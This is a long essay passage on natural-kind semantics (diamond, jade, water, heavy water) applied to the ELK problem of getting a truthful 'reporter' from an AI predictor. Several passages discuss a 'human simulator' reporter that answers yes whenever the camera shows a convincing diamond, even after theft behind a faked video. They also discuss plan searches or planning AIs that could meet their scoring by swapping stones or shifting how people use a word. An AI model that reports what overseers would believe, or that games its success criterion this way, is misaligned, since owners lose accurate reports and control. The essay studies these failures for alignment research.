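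A layperson's list might contain little more than sparkle, hardness and price. A jeweller would add test results, and a mineralogist would probably add the crystal structure. If the role requires that structure, the stone of X doesn't fill it, and the role reading gives the same answer as the referent reading.

Lewis's requirement that everyone know the platitudes seems to favour the layperson, but it may not keep the structure out altogether, because it is now fairly common knowledge that diamonds are carbon. Whoever writes the list has to exclude composition on purpose, even if everyone knows it, to keep the role separate from whatever fills it.

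The date matters as well, because beliefs change. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers two policies for a theory that scientists later revise. If its words always take their meaning from the current version, their meanings shift constantly without anyone noticing. If they keep their original meaning, the historian of physics knows more than the physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis finds either policy defensible despite its drawbacks and hopes that the truth lies in between. A reporter's designers could put a date on their list so that they know which version the reporter is using, though people might later want a different one.

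### History-laden and history-free roles

Clause 6 differs from the others because it concerns the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two definitions that Jackson's method might produce for "water". One describes what the liquid is like, defining water as the actual chemical kind in our environment that is clear and drinkable and fills the lakes. The other traces the word back to the samples people were talking about, defining water as the actual natural kind that has been the main cause of our community's past use of the word.

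A *history-laden role* requires diamond to be the stuff we have been digging up and calling "diamond". A *history-free role* leaves this out and asks only what the material is like and what it can do. On the list above, the history-laden role makes clause 6 compulsory and the history-free role deletes it. If the vault's camera shows a convincing diamond in every case, the answers are:

| What is in the vault | History-free role | History-laden role | Human simulator |
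|---|---|---|---|
| A mined stone of C | yes | yes | yes |
| The stone of X | yes | no | yes |
| An ordinary glass fake | no | no | yes |
| A hologram | no | no | yes |

In these four cases, the history-laden role gives the same answers as the referent reading, because the stuff we have been digging up is C, and requiring that stuff amounts to requiring C. Someone who thinks of diamond as a role may therefore still deny that X is diamond, if the role includes the past. X counts as diamond only under the history-free role. The difference between the two roles matters more for predictions about a future in which the usual stones have changed.

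### Do speakers know enough to fix a role?

Chalmers and Jackson hold that every word of the relevant kind has a primary intension, and that speakers can in principle know its verdicts a priori. A reporter using the role reading needs only a list, or a stock of verdicts that people are willing to stand by. Several well-known objections apply only to the stronger claims, but some also apply to the list.

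Kripke argued that people can refer to things they know very little about. Many people know that Feynman and Gell-Mann were physicists but know nothing that distinguishes them, yet they use each name for the right man. Others believe only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which is false, but they still refer to Einstein when they use his name. These are arguments from ignorance and error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them from a third argument, which is based on what might turn out to be false. It could turn out that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and Gödel stole the proof, so nobody knows a priori that Gödel proved it, even though he did.

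Chalmers and Jackson reply that a speaker's associations often concern other people's use of a word. For example, "Gödel" might pick out, roughly, the person my sources call "Gödel". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply answers the arguments from ignorance and error if speakers know such things about their sources. It answers the third argument only if speakers know these things a priori, which is much more controversial.

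The arguments from ignorance and error count against a role based on one person's beliefs. A buyer may know only that diamonds are expensive gems, which is also true of emeralds, so the designers should ask people who know about stones. The third argument counts only against the claim to a priori knowledge. If the stones in our rings turned out to be soft, clause 2 would be false of them, and the stuff we call diamond would not fit the role.

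A reporter can't use the standard "whatever the experts call diamond" unless the experts have a standard of their own, and they can't all defer to one another. Some critics also doubt that speakers share a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Williamson's view that fluent speakers don't need to share a single core of agreement, and other critics argue that people can keep talking about the same thing if they are committed to a common practice. Jackson answers that speakers' standards must at least be similar, or everyday requests would fail.

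But rough similarity may not be enough for a stone of X. People who have always agreed about ordinary stones could disagree about this one, and a jeweller and a drilling company might have good reasons to. The reporter therefore needs either a list its users have agreed on or some way to tell whose list applies.

Byrne and Pryor (2006) object that two-dimensional semantics credits speakers with knowledge they lack, namely knowledge of a property that only the thing they are naming has. Chalmers replies that speakers need only be able to work out the referent if they had full information and reflected ideally. Even a child who can't do this may be subject to rational norms about how to update beliefs. That may save the theory, but a reporter's trainers need answers that real people can give. A written list is more useful to them, and it doesn't depend on what each speaker knows.

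### Does the role give the meaning of the word?

Block and Stalnaker (1999) ask what has to stay constant when we look for the word "water" in another world. If only the spelling stays constant, the word could mean anything there. If the reference stays constant, the word always picks out H2O. Holding something in between constant, such as descriptive content, seems to assume the kind of meaning the theory was supposed to establish. Soames (2005) similarly objects that "water" on Twin Earth is a word with a different meaning, so what it refers to there is irrelevant to our word.

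Chalmers answers both by saying that, as with world G, the verdicts are about our own word, so nobody has to find or interpret a word in another world. Soames also argues that names and natural kind words do not abbreviate descriptions that contain "actual", and Chalmers agrees that they need not. None of this damages the written role, because a reporter that applies the six clauses to a real stone doesn't have to say what anyone means by "diamond" in another world, and the list need not be a synonym for the word.

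Soames and several others also object that when we talk about water, we seem to be talking about H2O, not about whatever does water's job. Two-dimensionalists reply that the secondary intension accounts for this. If the critics are right, a list of clauses would still describe the diamond role correctly, but an owner who asks about a diamond may not be asking about that role.

### Do the verdicts depend on experience?

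According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block and Stalnaker, as well as Byrne and Pryor, also argue that the verdicts are not a priori, because people judge whether something is water with a folk theory that they learned from experience and that more experience could correct. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the description of the scenario can include any relevant evidence. On their view, experience may have caused people's understanding of the word, but it does not have to justify the verdict. They add that if someone's understanding changed enough to justify a different verdict, the word's meaning would have changed.

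The reporter's designers don't need to take sides on this. A list that people learned entirely from experience would work just as well if it is reasonably accurate.

Schroeter's objection is more troublesome for them. She argues that such a change of verdict need not be a change of meaning, because successful inquiry can give people good reason to classify things differently while still using the same concept. She also doubts that a stable inner template guides their judgements. Chalmers has defended the stability of meaning at length in later work. But whichever of them is right, people's verdicts may change, and a reporter trained on the old verdicts would then give answers its users no longer accept. Dating the list makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

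The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection from Dowell (2008), who argues that people can reach different verdicts when they suppose something than when they believe it. Someone who accepts an imaginary stone made of X as a diamond might refuse to call it one if they found it in their own ring. Defenders of a priori verdicts can explain such a mismatch as imperfect reasoning or a change of concept. But the trainers would still have a problem, because they collect verdicts about imagined stones for a reporter that has to answer questions about real ones.

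## Finding the cases where the readings give different answers

For questions about the present, imagining a strange stone in the vault cannot produce a divergence case. The two intensions agree at the real world, where both are read from the same cell of the table, so any stone that a thief brings in is a diamond on both intensions or on neither. Chalmers lists this agreement among the core claims of two-dimensional semantics, and it still holds when the asker and the time of asking are marked at the centre of the world.

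The role reading can still disagree with the referent reading about a stone that is here now, because it tests the stone itself against a written list. Often, though, they agree. If the list includes the clause about history, and exactly one material satisfies the list and fits it well, then the word refers to that material and the readings agree about every stone. They can disagree about a present stone only if one of these conditions fails. The list may leave out history, several materials may satisfy it, the stuff people call diamond may fit it badly, or nothing may fit it at all.

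### Predicted futures share our past

A planning AI mostly faces questions about the future, such as "If we carry out this plan, will there be a diamond in the vault?" The primary intension may seem to matter more for these questions, because it picks out X in world B, and a plan might lead to a future in which people's stones are X.

But no plan leads to B, because in B the stones have always been X. The argument runs as follows:

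1. Up to the moment of asking, the stones that people mined, sold and called diamonds were C.
2. Every future that the predictor forecasts continues from that moment, so it includes the same past.
3. A history-laden role requires diamond to be the stuff we have been calling "diamond". For a question asked now, this depends only on the past.
4. A history-laden role therefore picks out C in every predicted future, even one where X has replaced C in every ring and drill.
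5. The referent reading picks out C there too, because "diamond" is rigid.
6. A history-free role depends on what a material is like and what it can do at the later date. If X does the job by then, X counts as diamond.

| | Filled the role until now | Fills the role later | History-laden role picks out | History-free role picks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A future where nothing changes | C | C | C | C |
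| A future where X replaces C | C | X | C | X |
| World B | X | X | X | X |

So a plan can change our column in the original table but not our row. Only a discovery about what our stones have been all along could show that we are in row B.

The grammar of the question doesn't change this. "If we carry out this plan, there will be a diamond" is an indicative conditional. Chalmers, citing Weatherson (2002), describes an analysis on which "If P, then Q" is acceptable if the primary intension of Q is true in the epistemically nearest scenario where the primary intension of P is true. Even on this analysis, "diamond" picks out C rather than X, because the nearest scenario in which the plan goes ahead still has our past in it. We get the same result if we ask what *would* be in the vault.

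This all assumes that the centre stays at the moment of asking. If the reporter moves the centre to the date of the forecast, "we" are the people of that date, and the stuff they have been calling diamond may include decades' worth of X. An AI whose plans were scored this way could succeed by changing what jewellers sell, or even just how people use the word. The designers can prevent this by fixing the date of the question as well as that of the list.

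### A plan with three outcomes

Suppose the predictor assigns probabilities to three possible outcomes of a plan. The original stone stays in the vault with probability 0.90. With probability 0.08, a stone of X replaces it and passes every test in the role. With probability 0.02, a thief takes the stone and fakes the video. Someone asks, "Is there a diamond in the vault?"

| Outcome | Probability | Referent reading | History-laden role | History-free role | Human simulator |
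|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original stays | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X replaces it | 0.08 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Theft behind a faked video | 0.02 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Probability of yes** | | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.98** | **1.00** |

If the owner accepts only plans that score at least 0.95, this plan fails under the referent reading and the history-laden role but passes under the history-free role. The human simulator also scores it high enough to pass, but it would do the same for a plan that was certain to end in theft, as long as the video was convincing.

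A reporter that could only say yes or no would hide the difference between the readings. By the standard of Friedl and colleagues, the honest answer is the one that is more probable according to the system's own model, which is yes on both the referent reading and the history-free role. Designers who want to see the difference therefore need to ask for probabilities.

The choice of reading can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose a second plan keeps the original stone with probability 0.93 and otherwise ends in theft behind a faked video. It scores 0.93 on both the referent reading and the history-free role, which is better than the first plan on the referent reading but worse on the history-free role. The human simulator gives both plans 1.00, so it ranks them equally. A search that ranks plans by the history-free role does not penalize swapping the original stone for X, so if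 X were easier to guard, the search would tend to find plans that make the swap.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a test that would give 0.90 here without defining "diamond". (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".) The test would find the usual explanation for the diamond's appearance on camera, roughly that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, and then check whether it still applies. The explanation doesn't apply if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tampers with the camera.

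The test is stricter than the referent reading. The Alignment Research Center considers a robber who leaves a replica with every atom in the right position. The replica is C and does everything a diamond does, so it counts as a diamond on both the referent and role readings. But the arrangement of atoms did not stay stable in the usual way, so the test flags an anomaly. The test comes closer to tracking one particular stone than a kind of stuff, and it still depends on a notion of explanation that the Alignment Research Center has not yet made precise.

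### Two stones called jade

Jade is a real case of a role with more than one filler. Putnam observed that the word applies to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which look alike but differ in chemistry. Neil Levy's (2004) review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* explains that Putnam thought Chinese speakers had used their word for both minerals from the beginning. If so, the word refers to both, and the answer to "Is there jade in this box?" is yes on both readings, whichever of the two minerals the box contains.

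Joseph LaPorte disputes this history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, the book under review. He rejects the view that scientists discover what the words for kinds have meant all along. According to Levy, LaPorte says that Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite, and that they immediately recognized it as a different mineral. This put them in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth. By Putnam's reasoning, they should have refused to call the new stone jade, but they accepted it as jade after a period of debate. LaPorte concludes that the word had been vague and that either decision would have been correct.

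Suppose a merchant who has known only nephrite asks whether a chest contains jade, and the chest contains jadeite. On the role reading, the answer is yes, at least if the role is the traditional one. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, report that the Chinese traditionally defined jade by "virtues" such as toughness, hardness, a fine texture and a glossy lustre, without mentioning where the stone came from. On the referent reading, the answer is no according to Putnam's theory. If LaPorte is right, the referent reading has no answer until people decide whether jadeite counts as jade.

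The European word has a different history, which Hughes and colleagues take largely from Ian Hacking's *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007). In the sixteenth century, the Spanish found people in Mesoamerica using a stone, jadeite, to treat pains in the side and lower back, and named it after that part of the body. The name became "jade" in French and English. The American Museum of Natural History, in *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, adds that the American supply had disappeared by the mid-seventeenth century. Europeans who had forgotten the stone applied its name to carvings arriving from China.

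The French chemist Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. After British and French soldiers looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, many of its jades reached Europe. In 1863 Damour found that the bright green ones differed in composition from nephrite, and he named their mineral "jadeite". On this account, Europeans had used the word "jade" for both minerals before anyone in Europe knew there were two, so they never faced the choice that LaPorte describes. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* notes that experts came to regard jade as two natural kinds, but that nobody encouraged the public to change its use of the word.

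Levy also doubts that the Chinese case refutes Putnam. If the Chinese distinguish the two minerals, their use of one word for both may be no more significant than our sometimes calling koalas "bears". The Chinese did have a separate term for Burmese jade, *fei cui*. Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026) finds that a Chinese writer used it for the stone in 1719, and that by the late eighteenth century the best *fei cui* cost more than nephrite from Xinjiang. This supports Levy's point that people didn't treat the stones as just one stuff, but the prices also show that buyers did not regard Burmese jade as a fake. According to Hughes and colleagues, some traditionalists still feel that jadeite lacks nephrite's rich history, and they seem to have in mind a role that includes this history.

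Outright fakes are easier to classify. Hughes and colleagues bought white pebbles in a Guangzhou market that looked like nephrite, but several turned out to be glass, which was less dense and had a refractive index of about 1.51 instead of nephrite's 1.61. The glass might have fooled a human simulator, but it isn't jade on either reading.

A reporter could not avoid these complications by asking about "jadeite" instead of "jade". Lotus Gemology's *Broken Bangle* (2024) points out that the gem sold as jadeite is a rock containing three different minerals. The reporter also can't assume that a gem's name applies to every stone of the same mineral. Levy gives LaPorte's contrast between topaz and ruby. People first called only yellow stones topaz, but extended the word to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. They kept "ruby" for red stones and excluded others that differ only in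 colour. If a plan turned a ruby blue, the same mineral would still be in the vault, but it would no longer be a ruby.

### Isotopes and heavy water

Some differences are too fine for earlier speakers to have taken a position on them. In a 1983 essay, Keith Donnellan challenged Kripke and Putnam using isotopes, which are atoms of one element with the same nuclear charge but different weights. If speakers knew nothing of isotopes, it is hard to see how their use of "hydrogen" or "gold" could have settled whether the word applied to a heavier isotope.

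Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, discusses LaPorte's version of the problem. Scientists who have never heard of isotopes travel to a planet whose rivers contain heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. Fish from Earth soon die in it, so the travellers conclude that it isn't water. Their colleagues at home discover isotopes and decide that deuterium is hydrogen and heavy water is water. LaPorte denies that the travellers made a mistake, because earlier usage didn't settle whether heavy water was water.

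Chemists had long debated whether nuclear charge should define an element when, in 1923, their international union proposed to redefine the elements in light of isotopes. In the 1930s Ida Noddack objected that electrolysis can separate the isotopes of hydrogen, so they are not chemically identical, and she proposed a system of about 260 "isotope-elements".

Hendry nevertheless thinks that the names of the elements always had a definite reference. Antoine Lavoisier, who introduced the name "hydrogen" in the 1780s, used "element" to mean something that survives chemical change and explains how its compounds behave. Nuclear charge explains that behaviour far better than weight does. Lavoisier's methods for preparing hydrogen also collected atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, whatever they weighed. Hendry regards heavy water as a rare exception, since it slows some metabolic processes by a factor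 of six or seven, whereas the heavier isotope of chlorine slows reactions by a factor of only about 1.01.

This argument is convincing for a chemist's use of element names, but less so for ordinary uses of "water". Hendry extends it to compounds only if the same interests govern their names, and a person who wants to fill a fish tank has other interests. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, points out that Putnam always held that what counts as a natural kind is relative to interests.

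Suppose the owner of the tank asks a reporter whether it contains water, and it contains heavy water. If the role includes keeping fish alive, the answer on the role reading is no. On the referent reading, the answer is yes if Hendry is right. This reverses the usual case, because the stuff is present but doesn't do the job. Isotopes are unlikely to cause this problem for diamond, because isotope effects shrink quickly as atoms get heavier, so a stone of heavier carbon would behave much like any other diamond.

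### Usage that could have gone either way

The jade carvers in LaPorte's story knew they had a choice, but Mark Wilson, in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), describes people who make one without noticing. Druids on an isolated island have applied their word "bird" only to ordinary birds. When an aeroplane arrives from the sky, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they take it for granted that aeroplanes are birds. If they had first found the same aeroplane wrecked in the forest, they would have called it a house and later denied that aeroplanes are birds.

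The Druids' earlier use of the word, their beliefs and the birds around them are the same in both stories, so it is hard to find anything in their past that makes one outcome correct and the other a mistake. Yet in each story the Druids think they are applying the word as they always have.

The same could happen with X. People may come to call it a new sort of diamond if they first see it in a jeweller's window with an honest label and a high price, or a fake if they first hear of it at a fraud trial. A reporter that has to answer before either event might have no settled usage to follow. An AI that plans on people's behalf might bring about one of these events and thereby influence which answer they later accept.

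### Poor fillers and empty roles

Oxygen is a case where the stuff people were talking about didn't fit their theory of it very well. Hendry explains that Lavoisier took oxygen to be the characteristic component of acids, and the name comes from Greek words for "acid" and "producing". But hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen.

Suppose Lavoisier asks a reporter whether a flask contains oxygen, and it does. On the referent reading, the answer is yes. On the role reading, the answer is also yes if a filler needs to satisfy only most of the list, as Lewis proposed. If a filler must satisfy the clause about acids, the answer is no, because no substance does everything Lavoisier expected of oxygen. So whether the readings differ when the filler is poor depends on how strictly people apply the list.

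No single thing fills the whole explanatory role that phlogiston was supposed to fill. According to Hendry, phlogiston's defenders complained that Lavoisier's new system of chemical names left it out, and that oxygen and caloric, the supposed matter of heat, had together taken over its role. Oxygen is real, but caloric, like phlogiston, turned out not to exist.

If someone asks whether a log contains phlogiston, the answer is therefore no on the role reading, and no on the referent reading too, because the word refers to nothing. The two readings agree, but a bare no could mislead the asker, who might infer that this log is unusual and won't burn. (Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, raises a similar problem.)

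A phrase can refer to something real even when a word inside it does not. Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and the theory behind the phrase was wrong. If Priestley asked whether a jar of oxygen contained dephlogisticated air, the reporter could still say yes on the referent reading, because the samples he had named were oxygen. It could also say yes on a role reading based on how the gas affects a flame.

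### Physics in a new vocabulary

An AI may describe a diamond in unfamiliar terms even when neither the role nor the stuff has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *diamond maximizer* is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose its world model treats atoms as basic, and its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. The AI then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model has no basic item called a carbon atom, so its goal may no longer refer to anything.

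This is a serious engineering problem, but the readings give the same answer here. A carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and once the designers restate their definition in these terms, it covers the same stones as before. Those stones are still C, still scratch glass, and still sell for high prices. The Alignment Research Center similarly contrasts a simple predictor that treats a diamond as a basic object with one that models photons reflecting off patterns of atoms. A question about the diamond has the same answer in both.

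The translation may still be very difficult. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a reader describes a predictor that tracks billions of subatomic particles. To answer a question about the diamond, the reporter has to find the particles that make it up, which may take a more complicated program than imitating a human would. If the designers penalise complexity in training, they may get the human simulator instead. This is a reason to worry about what the reporter will learn, but the right answer is still clear.

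A crude definition can make the readings seem to give different answers in such a case. Hendry points out that even in pure water, some H2O molecules split into charged particles, or ions, and others link up into larger clusters. A reporter that required every particle to be an H2O molecule would conclude that no lake contains water. Hendry argues that the ions must be part of the water because they make it conduct electricity, and defines water as the substance made from H2O molecules, even if some of them break up as it forms. Under that definition, the same lakes contain water in both the detailed model and the everyday one.

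In the verdicts below, the role is history-free. A history-laden role would give the same answers as the referent reading for the vault.

| Question | Role reading | Referent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a diamond in the vault after X replaces the original? | yes | no |
| Is there a diamond in the vault after a theft behind a faked video? | no | no |
| Is jadeite jade, for a buyer who has known only nephrite? | yes | no for Putnam, unsettled for LaPorte |
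| Is there water in a fish tank full of heavy water? | no, if the role includes keeping fish alive | yes for Hendry, unsettled before the discovery of isotopes for LaPorte |
| Is an aeroplane a bird, for Druids who have never seen one? | depends on which features are in the role | unsettled |
| Is there oxygen in Lavoisier's flask? | no, if the clause about acids is compulsory | yes |
| Does the log contain phlogiston? | no | no |
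| Is there a diamond in the vault if the AI's model lists only particles and the original stone is still there? | yes | yes |

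## Finding out which reading people use: experiments and trade rules

The stone of X is imaginary, but since the 1990s psychologists and philosophers have asked people about similar cases, with water, gold, cats and tigers in place of diamond. They usually want to know whether appearance or hidden structure decides what belongs to a kind, which is close to asking whether people use the role reading or the referent reading, but not quite the same. Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that a description can mention hidden structure. "Tungsten", for example, may mean the element with atomic number 74. Martí also quotes Putnam's remark that the liquid we call "water" could have turned out to have nothing important in common except its superficial features, in which case those features would have decided what counts as water. So when people sort samples by appearance, this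 does not show that a written role fixes what their word refers to.

### Does more H2O make a liquid water?

Malt (1994) tested whether people think of water as H2O. If they do, their beliefs about how much H2O a liquid contains should predict whether they call it water. *Water Is Not H2O* describes four experiments with 159 undergraduates. In one, students estimated the percentage of H2O in liquids that people call water and in liquids that they don't. Their average estimate was 91% for tea, which isn't called water, and 83% for salt water, which is. They thought most of the other liquids not called water were mainly H2O too. In another experiment, a liquid's importance in human life was a better predictor than its estimated H2O content of how typical a kind of water it seemed.

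Barbara Abbott replied that tea *is* water with something added. She argued that people say "tea" because it is the more informative name, and that "water" is vague about how much impurity it allows. If Abbott is right, someone who says "that's not water, it's tea" is choosing a useful word and may agree completely with someone who calls it water about what is in the cup.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's experiments with Italian chemists and laypeople. On average, laypeople estimated that the waters were 69% H2O and the other liquids 51%, while chemists estimated 96% and 68%. When other laypeople and chemists rated how typical each water was, its importance in human life accounted for 76% of the variation in laypeople's ratings and 65% in chemists'. Estimated H2O content accounted for almost none of the variation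 among laypeople and about 5% among chemists.

Chemists did differ from laypeople when a question drew attention to composition. They were more willing to agree that various waters were "only partly water", but just as willing to call the same liquids types of water. They seem to have a stricter standard that they don't use in ordinary classification.

These results count against the idea that being mostly H2O is enough to make something water. They are weaker evidence about X, because tea contains H2O but has a different role, which makes it more like the heavy water in the fish tank than like a new material in a ring.

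### Robot cats and mistaken experts

Putnam imagined a case, much like Kripke's demon cats, in which cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. The robots are cats if "cat" refers to the things people have been applying it to, but not if the role requires being an animal.

Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton, in *Essentialism, Word Use, and Concepts* (1996), gave participants a version of the story featuring a cat called Tibby. In one experiment 58% answered as Putnam's view predicts, and in the other 76% did. Some participants, 31% in the first experiment and 15% in the second, gave seemingly contradictory answers. They assigned the same truth value to "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars".

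In *Psychological Essentialism and Semantic Externalism* (2009), Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja studied how people judge their own earlier answers. Participants read about a substance that resembled a familiar one and that experts believed had the same deep structure. They decided whether it was the familiar substance, then learned that the experts had been wrong and said whether their first answer had been strictly correct. About 69% of the responses fitted the view that deep structure had determined the correct answer from the start, which is what Putnam said about Archimedes and the false gold. A theory on which the word has two senses can also accommodate those responses, and 28% of the responses fitted such a theory.

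### Twin Earth for people who aren't philosophers

Putnam expected people to agree that the Twin Earth liquid is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story, about water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories the new thing matched the familiar one in every observable way but had a different inner nature. Participants then chose between saying that it was a member of the kind, that it wasn't, or that there was a sense in which it was but ultimately also a sense in which it was not truly one at all. For the perfect look-alikes, they chose as follows:

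| Answer | Gold | Tiger | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is | 6% | 21% | 21% |
| It is not | 26% | 37% | 25% |
| In one sense yes, in another no | 68% | 42% | 54% |

Only a quarter of the participants therefore chose Putnam's own verdict on water. But some may have chosen the double answer because it was a comfortable compromise. Between 15% and 25% of the participants chose it even when the new thing neither looked like the familiar kind nor shared its structure. The stories may also have encouraged it, because each look-alike version ends with scientists reporting that the difference "is immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which comes close to telling the reader that there are two standards. Tobia and colleagues took these versions unchanged from a paper by Corcoran to avoid tilting them towards their own hypothesis.

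A second experiment, with 182 people, tested the two halves of the double answer separately. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), participants gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that in a sense the look-alike belonged to the kind, and 4.39 to the claim that in a sense it did not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Other researchers have not found two senses. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, describes three experiments in which speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgements were also gradual, varying with how similar a new sample was to the standard ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), by Haukioja and colleagues, tested for ambiguity directly. They gave 600 people stories about newly discovered samples, such as a water-like substance not made of H2O, and used three different sets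 of questions to probe their judgements. The results did not support the prediction that the words have two extensions, and they fitted the traditional view that underlying essence is the only criterion.

Researchers using very similar stories have variously reported that most people see two senses, that people judge by degrees, and that only structure counts.

### How the question changes the answer

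Michael Devitt had argued that many experiments on proper names asked people for their opinions about what a name refers to, when they should have tested how people use it. Experiments that tested use found that people used proper names much as Kripke said. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), Devitt and Porter applied this method to words for living things. The result was not the vindication of Kripke and Putnam that they had expected and hoped for.

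In one test, participants read a story about some organisms and chose between two statements. One classified the organisms by the description people associate with the word, and the other ignored that description. Their choices split close to 50–50. Two other groups each saw only one of the statements and marked it true or false, and a clear majority of each group accepted the one they saw. Unless the groups happened to be very different, many people who accepted one statement would also have accepted the other.

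A reporter's trainers could easily make this mistake. If they show people the stone of X and ask, "Is it true that this is a diamond?", most may say yes. Most may also say yes if asked whether it is true that this is *not* a diamond.

Answers also vary between populations. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, ran three studies with 1,723 people, the first of them in ten countries. One scenario was a version of Twin Earth, and in the other an explosion turns lemons into something like oranges. According to Mazzuca and colleagues' summary, Indian and Indonesian participants were more likely than Americans to say that essence determines what something is in the lemon story, but less likely to say so in the water story. Cultures therefore can't simply be ranked from more to less essentialist. More educated participants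 tended to give essence more weight, particularly for water. In the third study, changing only the wording of the question changed people's answers.

The purpose of the classification also affects people's answers, though less strongly. Tobia and colleagues told some of 456 participants that a university had to supply its science students with water for a practical test, and told others that a town required approval for home pools of water. (The gold and tiger stories had parallel rules.) Then they asked whether the Twin Earth substance belonged to the kind. People told about the town's rule agreed more than those told about the science test, and people told about neither fell in between.

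The same thing happened with a more realistic example, salmon with modified genes that are otherwise just like ordinary salmon. Both 150 people online and 193 people from graduate programmes at elite universities were more willing to call the fish salmon when the setting was a farmers' market than when it was a laboratory. But the setting accounted for only 4 to 7% of the variation in answers, so knowing why someone asks is far from enough to predict which reading they will use.

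### Three explanations of the mixed answers

Each word may have a single sense to which both appearance and structure contribute, much as sugar and vitamins both count towards whether a drink is healthy. The stone of X would then be a borderline diamond. This explains the gradual judgements in *Reports from Twin Earth* very well. Genone and Lombrozo also favour a theory of this type in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012). In two experiments, they found that the same individuals drew on both descriptions and causal history. This matters because a divided result could otherwise come from a mixture of people who always go by descriptions and people who never do. Devitt and Porter also end up defending a hybrid theory.

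On the second explanation, the word has two related senses, as "book" can mean a bound object or the work printed in it. The stone of X is then plainly a diamond in one sense and plainly not in the other, rather than a borderline case. This makes the apparent contradictions about Tibby easier to understand, because a person can switch senses between statements. It also predicts that the double answer will be popular, but it predicts strong agreement with each half of that answer. Tobia and colleagues, who lean towards two senses, admit that they found only moderate agreement. As a control, they suggest asking people about a man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall. "Tall" presumably has one sense with a blurry edge. If people readily say that he is tall in one sense and not in another, the double answer is just a way to describe borderline cases. The 2023 study by Haukioja and colleagues counts more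 directly against two senses.

The third explanation appeals to context. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for natural kinds sometimes take a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversational setting. The laboratory and the pool rule fit this well. But context can be added to either of the other explanations. The setting may select between two senses, or it may change how much weight appearance and structure get within a single sense. The context experiments therefore show that purpose matters, but not which of these effects it has. Tobia and colleagues also raise the possibility that the word keeps both meanings in every setting, and that the setting affects only which one comes to mind.

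A defender of Putnam can still say that in everyday settings people use "water" loosely for things that aren't literally water. Tobia and colleagues find this less plausible because people give double answers in other cases too. People will say that a woman who looks after her children only to seem caring is a mother in one sense but not in another, and they don't seem to mean that she is a mother only loosely speaking. Even if the defender is right, that would be little help to a reporter's designers, since their users would be speaking loosely much of the time.

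The evidence does not settle whether there is one sense or two. It gives much stronger support to the more modest claim that there is no stable majority verdict on a perfect look-alike for designers to look up.

### Laboratory-grown diamonds

The real diamond market has faced a related question. Manufacturers can grow diamonds with the same composition and crystal structure as mined ones. In our example, these stones are C, and they are as clear and hard as any other C. They differ from mined stones in origin, rarity and price.

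The US Federal Trade Commission publishes the *Jewelry Guides*, which explain to sellers what descriptions it considers deceptive. The guides used to define a diamond as a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon, crystallized in a particular way. In July 2018 the Commission removed the word "natural". It reasoned that mined stones had been the only diamonds on the market when it first used the definition in 1956, and that laboratory-grown diamonds have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones. The current definition therefore includes laboratory-grown diamonds but excludes the stone of X, however well that stone fills the role of a diamond.

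But the guides tell sellers to put a phrase such as "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created" immediately before the name of the stone, so that buyers know it did not come from a mine. The Commission therefore treats "diamond" as true of the stone but potentially misleading without such a phrase. The guides also reserve the unqualified word for stones with at least seventeen polished facets. A rough lump of mined C counts as a "rough diamond", which suggests that in a shop the unqualified word conveys the stone's condition as well as its material.

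The Gemological Institute of America, whose laboratory grades stones for the trade, still calls laboratory-grown stones "diamonds", but it no longer grades them on the scale that buyers use to judge how rare and valuable a mined stone is. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop giving them the same detailed colour and clarity grades as mined diamonds, and in October 2025 it began sorting them into "premium" and "standard", with neither label for stones that fall short. It explained that more than 95% of laboratory-grown diamonds entering the market fall into a very narrow range of colour and clarity, so a scale designed for the wide spread of natural stones does not suit them.

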